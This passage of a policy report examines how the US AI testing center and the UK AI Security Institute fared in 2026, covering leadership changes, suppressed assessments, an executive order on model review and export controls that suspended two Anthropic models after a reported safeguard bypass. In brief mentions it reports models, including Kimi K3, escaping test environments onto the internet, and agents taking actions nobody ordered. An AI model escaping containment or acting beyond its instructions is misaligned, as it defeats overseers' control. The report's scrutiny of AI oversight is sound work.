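In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but he left after four days. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. Neither account involves anything Burns did at the center. No statute set a term for the director or restricted the grounds for dismissal, so the administration did not need a reason. It replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first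 term.

In May the announcement of the three new agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The White House had told the center to remove it while officials finished an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The removal made it harder for outsiders to know which companies had promised what, though it did not in itself cancel the agreements.

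Trump signed the order on 2 June, assigning the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. About a week later the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The center kept testing and advising agencies internally. Some officials resented the change because they thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing. A national-security memo published around the same time listed security officials in its section on AI threats but omitted the center.

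The White House could impose the halt with a simple instruction because no law required the center to publish anything. Some companies and Republicans objected. OpenAI argued publicly for a stronger center. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported a larger role for the NSA but argued that published tests help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In the same month the government forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable and Mythos models. Transformer reports that the center's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision.

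Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's post had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. It had not done so by early November. Around the time Fall left, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and did not name the center as a participant, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

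On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the two directors' departures, the removed agreements page and the blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). Ten days before Khanna's request, five Democratic senators had written to the administration about its restrictions on access to AI models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their view that a predictable evaluation process "requires a statutory framework".

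Such letters carry little legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but a member of the minority normally cannot issue one alone. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) concerns the whole department and does not show what happened to Khanna's letter, but it suggests that the department expected no serious consequences from ignoring such requests.

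### What the center published before and after the halt

The center released two assessments in July, more than a month after the instruction to stop, so the halt was less complete than most accounts imply.

| Model and developer | Assessment released | Relative to the June halt |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | 30 September 2025 | Before |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Evaluated in November 2025 | Before |
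| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Before |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | After |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), tested with the UK | 23 July 2026, updated 12 August | After |

All five assessments concern Chinese models and include American ones mainly for comparison. The center also tests American models under its agreements, but the public learns little about the results. The White House may have allowed the July releases as exceptions because publicity about Chinese models served its own policy. Alternatively, the halt may have eased as officials carried out the June order. Neither explanation is certain, since the White House did not answer specific questions about the center in November.

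Khanna complained specifically that the center had stopped reporting on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to study this. The published summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with his complaint, since its key findings do not mention censorship or propaganda. CAISI (2026) found that at its release the model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released five months before the assessment, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

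On 24 November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest one listed in the news on the center's main page. The center has published other work since that assessment, so the common description that it has stopped publishing research is too broad. On 16 October it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. According to the National Law Review, the guidance recommends ten practices, including shutting down affected agents automatically and keeping tamper-resistant logs. The three bodies ask companies to report such incidents and near-misses to the center voluntarily, after meeting any legal reporting duties. The guidance creates no duty of its own, but it may eventually influence what courts and insurers count as reasonable care.

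The Kimi K3 assessment illustrates how little follows from a finding even when the center can publish it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), American and British testers gave the model 41 tasks that involved building attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code it chose, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

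The testers published this four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model for anyone to download. The center had no power to delay the release, and no American agency had a duty to respond. Khanna wrote that K3 escaped from a testing environment onto the open internet in August, and he asked the Commerce Department how it would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models.

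### Closer to the White House

On 4 October, five days after the order on terminology, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump tasked it with keeping America ahead and dealing with companies, consumers, religious organizations and others on the government's behalf. He did not describe it as a testing body, and the center's director is not among the members he named.

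A month later, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously and did not identify the office, which may or may not be the task force. Formally, the center's director still answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. But an informal arrangement can change who has real authority over the work, and it leaves no public order for Congress to examine.

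Some people see advantages in this closeness. In June the center had skilled staff and test results but took little part in the most important decisions about frontier models. If its staff brief the White House directly, their findings may reach decision-makers before they act. The British example gives this argument some support, because the chief technology officer of Britain's institute also advises the prime minister on AI. The House bill to codify the center would also give its director a direct route to the White House, but would establish it in a public statute.

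The argument about money is weaker, and published figures for the center's budget differ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the center receives over two years on top of its yearly appropriation. The same difference explains why Associated Press puts the center's budget at one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer reports that the British budget is almost six times as large. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

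Closer ties could help the center win another loan or a larger request in the President's budget. Kratsios told Congress in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", particularly to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry. But Congress still decides the annual appropriation, and Obernolte and other members favoured an increase before the new reporting arrangement.

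The risk is that officials will suppress or soften findings they dislike. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan technical experts in such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The record of 2026 supports the critics more than the optimists. The center had lost a director, a public list of agreements and most of its freedom to publish because of White House intervention, which had not yet brought it a larger appropriation.

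### What codification would secure

Two bills would put the center into statute. The stronger candidate, Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; House Science Committee, 2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish the center in NIST within 60 days and appoint a qualified director within three months. The secretary could then not abolish it or move it out of NIST without new legislation. The center would evaluate American and foreign frontier systems, run classified and unclassified tests, and report to Congress each year. It could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the Vice President's.

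Most of what happened in 2026 could have happened under this bill too.

| Event in 2026 | What the bill would change | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The administration replaced Burns after four days | The director must have suitable experience | It sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal |
| The agreements page disappeared | The center must run a process for voluntary agreements | It need not publish them |
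| Officials halted model assessments | The director decides whether to publish | Nothing requires publication, and the director's superiors could apply pressure |
| The June order gave benchmarking to other agencies | The director must be included in White House processes on AI policy and may send advice directly to the National Security Council | Other agencies need not follow the advice |
| The post of director stayed vacant | The secretary must appoint the first director within three months | It sets no deadline for later vacancies |

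The bill would help the center most in the publication and benchmarking disputes. To stop a report, a White House official would have to pressure a director to whom Congress had given the decision. That would be harder to defend in public than instructing an office with no statute, but a director who can be fired at any time might still give in.

Almost everything would remain voluntary for companies. They could decline to sign an agreement or adopt the center's standards, and they would have no duty to respond to its findings. The bill explicitly gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The center could not publish information that a company shares without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

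That restriction should encourage companies to be candid, for the reason Aghion and Tirole's model suggests, but it also limits how findings can be used. If a developer's own documents showed that its model can help design a pathogen, the center could warn the National Security Council, but a regulator could not use those documents as grounds for restricting the developer. It is less clear whether the restriction would also cover results from the center's own tests of a model the developer supplied. A court might have to decide, and companies would have good reason to argue that the restriction applies.

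The statute would also expire five years after enactment, although the bill authorizes $20 million a year until fiscal 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte considers $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million in committee, then withdrew the amendment because he could not say exactly how much the center needed. Transformer reports that a procedural rule also stopped lawmakers from authorizing more than $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on technical experts. The bill allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study whether the center should leave NIST.

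The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, which Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell reintroduced on 26 February 2026, puts more emphasis on standards and research. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Young's office, describes a center at NIST that would develop benchmarks, evaluations and voluntary guidelines. The bill would also create testbeds with the national laboratories, prize competitions and public datasets. It would secure the center's existence and its place at NIST, but companies would still choose whether to follow its standards.

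A draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would go further. It would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST to another part of the Commerce Department and have it license independent auditors of frontier developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft stalled, largely because most Democrats found its provision overriding many state AI laws too broad. The FRONTIER Act is one of the bills that would tie a finding to an official response.

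The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously on 25 June. In September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that models had escaped from test environments, he and nine other members from both parties urged House leaders to take up AI legislation that committees had already approved. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the House was about to leave for a recess lasting until after the November elections. It had apparently not voted on the bill by then. Sponsors will have to reintroduce either bill if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

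## June 2026: a voluntary review order and a compulsory suspension

When the White House told the US center to stop publishing assessments, officials were carrying out an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June 2026. The order invited developers to show their strongest models to the government before release, but no company had to take part. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend two models the company had released three days earlier. This power was separate from the review process, and the government could use it without reviewing a model first.

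### Executive Order 14409

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this leaves the decision to the head of an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and the order does not mention the US center.

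The NSA is a sensible choice for a cyber benchmark, since its staff know how foreign states attack networks. But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground. Officials also share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its model is covered.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development was covered, give officials access to it, and help them choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early. Officials get access for up to 30 days, so a developer could offer only two days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer's planned release to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets the model,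 although press accounts usually describe it as 30 days before release. The order does not oblige a developer to wait for the results or fix what the testers find.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the basis for a licence, but section 5 expressly preserves licensing powers that Congress has granted in other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue if officials kept its model for longer than 30 days.

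A voluntary scheme may also miss the models that matter most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### What officials delivered by the August deadline

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready on time, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order made the benchmark classified but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to read. The official said that the government does not have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

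On 4 August, officials presented the framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reconstructed its contents from sources and other press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit a version close to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees have limited access to it. If this is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals did not cover.

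Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, including the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to hand the NSA an unreleased model anyway. Smaller American laboratories feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

Critics who disagree about regulation both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on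 confidentiality, timing and the choice of trusted partners. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme.

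Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, after officials learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person here includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to some of Anthropic's own staff.

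The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the weakness. It disputed that the weakness justified a recall but complied.

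### Export control as response authority

Lutnick's power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Many exports need no licence, but BIS requires one for listed items going to particular countries and for any item going to certain buyers or uses, such as foreign military intelligence.

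Under these rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States makes a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a regulation, but it can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular product now needs a licence. The requirement starts at once, without public notice or comment. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025 about products for China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment, often before issuing a broader public rule. But BIS had never used one on anything like this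 scale, for every foreign person in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason.

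Together these provisions gave the department limited response authority. Export law controls who receives a product and does little to regulate whether the product is safe. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. The law also offers no obvious way to deal with a model that behaves dangerously inside its developer's own network if all the staff who work on it are Americans.

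### Is access to a model an export?

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a request and receives an answer, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that remote use without a transfer of technology or source code is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

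The department could answer that access can be as good as the technology itself. A foreign laboratory can "distil" a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* finds the argument weak because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. With great effort, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing a running program a release of its source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release of the underlying technology.

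Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed a different route in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He notes that the regulations define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which could include some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. This reading avoids the problem of release, since the user certainly receives the answer. It would support a control on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to develop.

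The letter was also broader than the military intelligence rule, which concerns particular users in particular countries. The letter applied worldwide, to ordinary civilians as well as intelligence officers. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The department could perhaps argue that an intelligence service can easily pose as a civilian in another country.

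Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face and thought the weights fit it best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who could fix the safeguards. The department could restrict public use only by relying on the more doubtful claim that using a model is an export.

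The courts may never settle the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Congress has exempted action under the 2018 act from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A challenger therefore has to show that officials went beyond their statute or violated the Constitution. The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, leaving no order for the court to cancel.

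### The partial release and the withdrawal

The licence requirement gave the department a strong bargaining position. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but not individually for hundreds of millions of users. It negotiated with officials instead.

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected cyber defenders | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
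| 26 June | US organisations on a government-approved list | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved organisations, with wider access under discussion | The public |

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the scope of the controls if circumstances changed, the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported.

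On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners whose names it had given to the government. It had shown officials the model beforehand and limited the release at their request. No letter required it to do so, and the framework that the June order called for was more than a month away. OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step. The request probably put more pressure on OpenAI than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it came two weeks after the government's action against Anthropic.

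The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic does not meet these obligations or if circumstances change. The agreement thus gave officials a say in how Anthropic releases future models, although the dispute concerned two existing ones.

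Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains a longer list of promises. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, the company will give designated government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with the testers, supply computing power for government testing, and tell officials about serious new ways around its safeguards. These promises go further than the June order's requests. Anthropic also wrote that Congress should make such rules law for all frontier developers equally.

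### What the government's own testers contributed

The US center belongs to the department that issued the letter, and it had access to Anthropic's models by agreement. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline and that Fall, then the center's director, received a briefing on the model's abilities. Politico's list of officials in the first discussions included several White House aides, the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick, but nobody from the center. Fall joined technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

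Public statements by Anthropic and the government confirm parts of this account. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic wrote that the US government, Britain's AI testing institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours in total helping it test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It did not name the center or describe what each tester found.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave the government's side to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Responding to reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled this and named the US center. He did not say what the center had found or whether it had recommended a suspension.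 His answer suggests that the center's work played some part, while Transformer's account suggests that the decision came from people closer to the President. Without the center's results, outsiders cannot tell how much weight officials gave them.

Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place and said the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they need not approve an "is informed" letter. This does not fully answer a question four House members from both parties had asked on 18 June. In Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they pointed out that the 2018 act requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. Lutnick had cited that part of the act as well as the rule on military intelligence,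 but Kessler's explanation covers only the letter procedure.

The center's clearest contribution was testing Anthropic's safeguards before the reversal. Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the center's researchers had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought so of the earlier safeguards, their view is hard to square with a suspension that officials justified by a failure of those safeguards. Both positions could still be consistent, because the center may have judged the safeguards strong compared with those of other models, while officials may have thought that even a small failure was unacceptable in a model with these abilities.

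The public learned of the verdict only from the company whose product the center had tested. Lutnick's announcement mentioned a BIS evaluation of "diversion risks" but not the center's work, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A favourable finding may well have helped end the suspension, but the public cannot check how the center reached that finding.

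### An emergency power, or an arbitrary one

Supporters of the suspension can point out that it worked quickly. The letter took effect on the day it arrived, although Congress had passed no law that let anyone stop a dangerous model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the company had refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough.

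On this reading, the letter was a last resort against a serious cyber risk, and it led to better safeguards within three weeks. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the lack of a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Critics could not judge the claim of emergency because the government did not publish its evidence or a standard that the model had failed. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models, including some from other developers, could reproduce the Fable 5 results in the report that had alarmed officials. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the department could have rebutted it by publishing its own comparison. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The House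 members asked whether officials had tested all models against the same standard, what would justify lifting the controls, and who would decide.

The lack of criteria also made it hard to rule out a political motive. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use since February, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the export controls. In August a federal judge ruled that his department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk under one statute. In September an appeals court upheld a similar designation under another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Neither ruling concerned the export letter, and official hostility towards Anthropic would not prove that the security concern was unfounded. But published findings would have let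 outsiders judge the decision without guessing at motives.

The suspension also hurt people it was supposed to protect, because defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new way of assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate security risks in models and proportionate remedies when it finds them. An official with a narrower power might have ordered Anthropic to restrict one kind of request while it repaired the filter.

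In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked how officials would tell an isolated weakness from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk, and whether affected companies would receive notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. These safeguards would slow the government down, though a law could let it act at once and require a hearing soon afterwards.

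After the letter, developers remained legally free to decline a review under the June order, but they could now expect a licence requirement if officials disliked the result. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path. The prospect of a licence requirement gives reviewers more influence than the text of the order does, and it may lead companies to submit models they otherwise would not have. It also leaves them unsure what they must do to avoid a letter. In October, after the White House accord, the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* still found it unclear when, how and on what grounds the government could intervene.

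## The UK AI Security Institute: influence without a statute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June 2026. No act of Parliament created the institute or set its tasks, and it cannot demand a model or delay a release. But it has far more money than the US center and regularly examines models before their public release. In November 2026, a letter from the institute also seems to have changed the Prime Minister's priorities.

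### How ministers created it and moved it

The British government legally acts as the Crown, which can do most things that a private person can do unless a statute prevents it. Ministers can therefore hire scientists, rent offices and sign agreements with companies without a new act. Lawyers call this the Ram doctrine, after a 1945 memorandum by Granville Ram, the government's chief legislative drafter. The Crown's ordinary powers do not let ministers impose duties on anyone, so an institute that relies on them can ask a company for a model but cannot compel the company to provide it.

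Spending needs Parliament's consent, but that consent can be very general. Each year Parliament approves a total for every department under broad headings, and ministers divide the money among their projects. Under a convention from 1932, a department should normally seek specific legislation before committing to a large and lasting expense, though an older, broader law is often enough. The Science and Technology Act 1965, for example, lets ministers pay for scientific research, which describes much of the institute's work.

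Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce from earlier that year. Labour won power in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, a pledge that Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, wants the party to revive. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The government never introduced that bill.

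On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and leave aside bias and freedom of speech, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's home at the time. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The same announcement publicised an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so the department was partnering with a company whose models its own institute tested.

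Ministers soon stopped mentioning the arm's-length plan in their answers to Parliament. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October when asked about binding regulatory functions. Neither minister ruled out powers for the institute or mentioned making it more independent.

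The position had not changed by 13 May 2026, when the King's Speech set out the government's legislative programme. The law firm Osborne Clarke counted 37 planned bills in its *Regulatory Outlook* and found no mention of further AI regulation. One of them, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could try out new AI products.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July and broke up DSIT. The government announced the changes on 21 July in a written ministerial statement (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). Its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, whose core functions now sit with the Prime Minister's staff in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Starmer had used the same method in June 2025 to move responsibility for government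 cyber security between departments, "effective immediately" (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). When a statute gives a function to a particular minister, moving it can require a formal order. The institute had no statutory functions, so its move probably needed only the Prime Minister's decision.

The lack of a statute has so far done little to threaten the institute's survival. It has outlasted two changes of prime minister, a change of governing party and the department that housed it, and its funding has grown. But it survived because each new government wanted to keep it. A prime minister who did not want to could close it with a statement like the one that moved it.

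The institute survived the breakup of DSIT, but Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, that the breakup will take time and money and leaves the AI minister's responsibilities split between two departments. The breakup also reversed the direction of Kyle's plan, which would have moved the institute further from ministers by making it an arm's-length body. The institute now shares an office with the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, which will use AI to "boost growth" and spread it through the public sector, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

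### Money, staff and access

In May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 staff, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The report puts the institute's government funding at £360 million (about $480 million), apparently over several years. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the annual budget at about £66 million and says the government granted £240 million in 2025. Ministers promised another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

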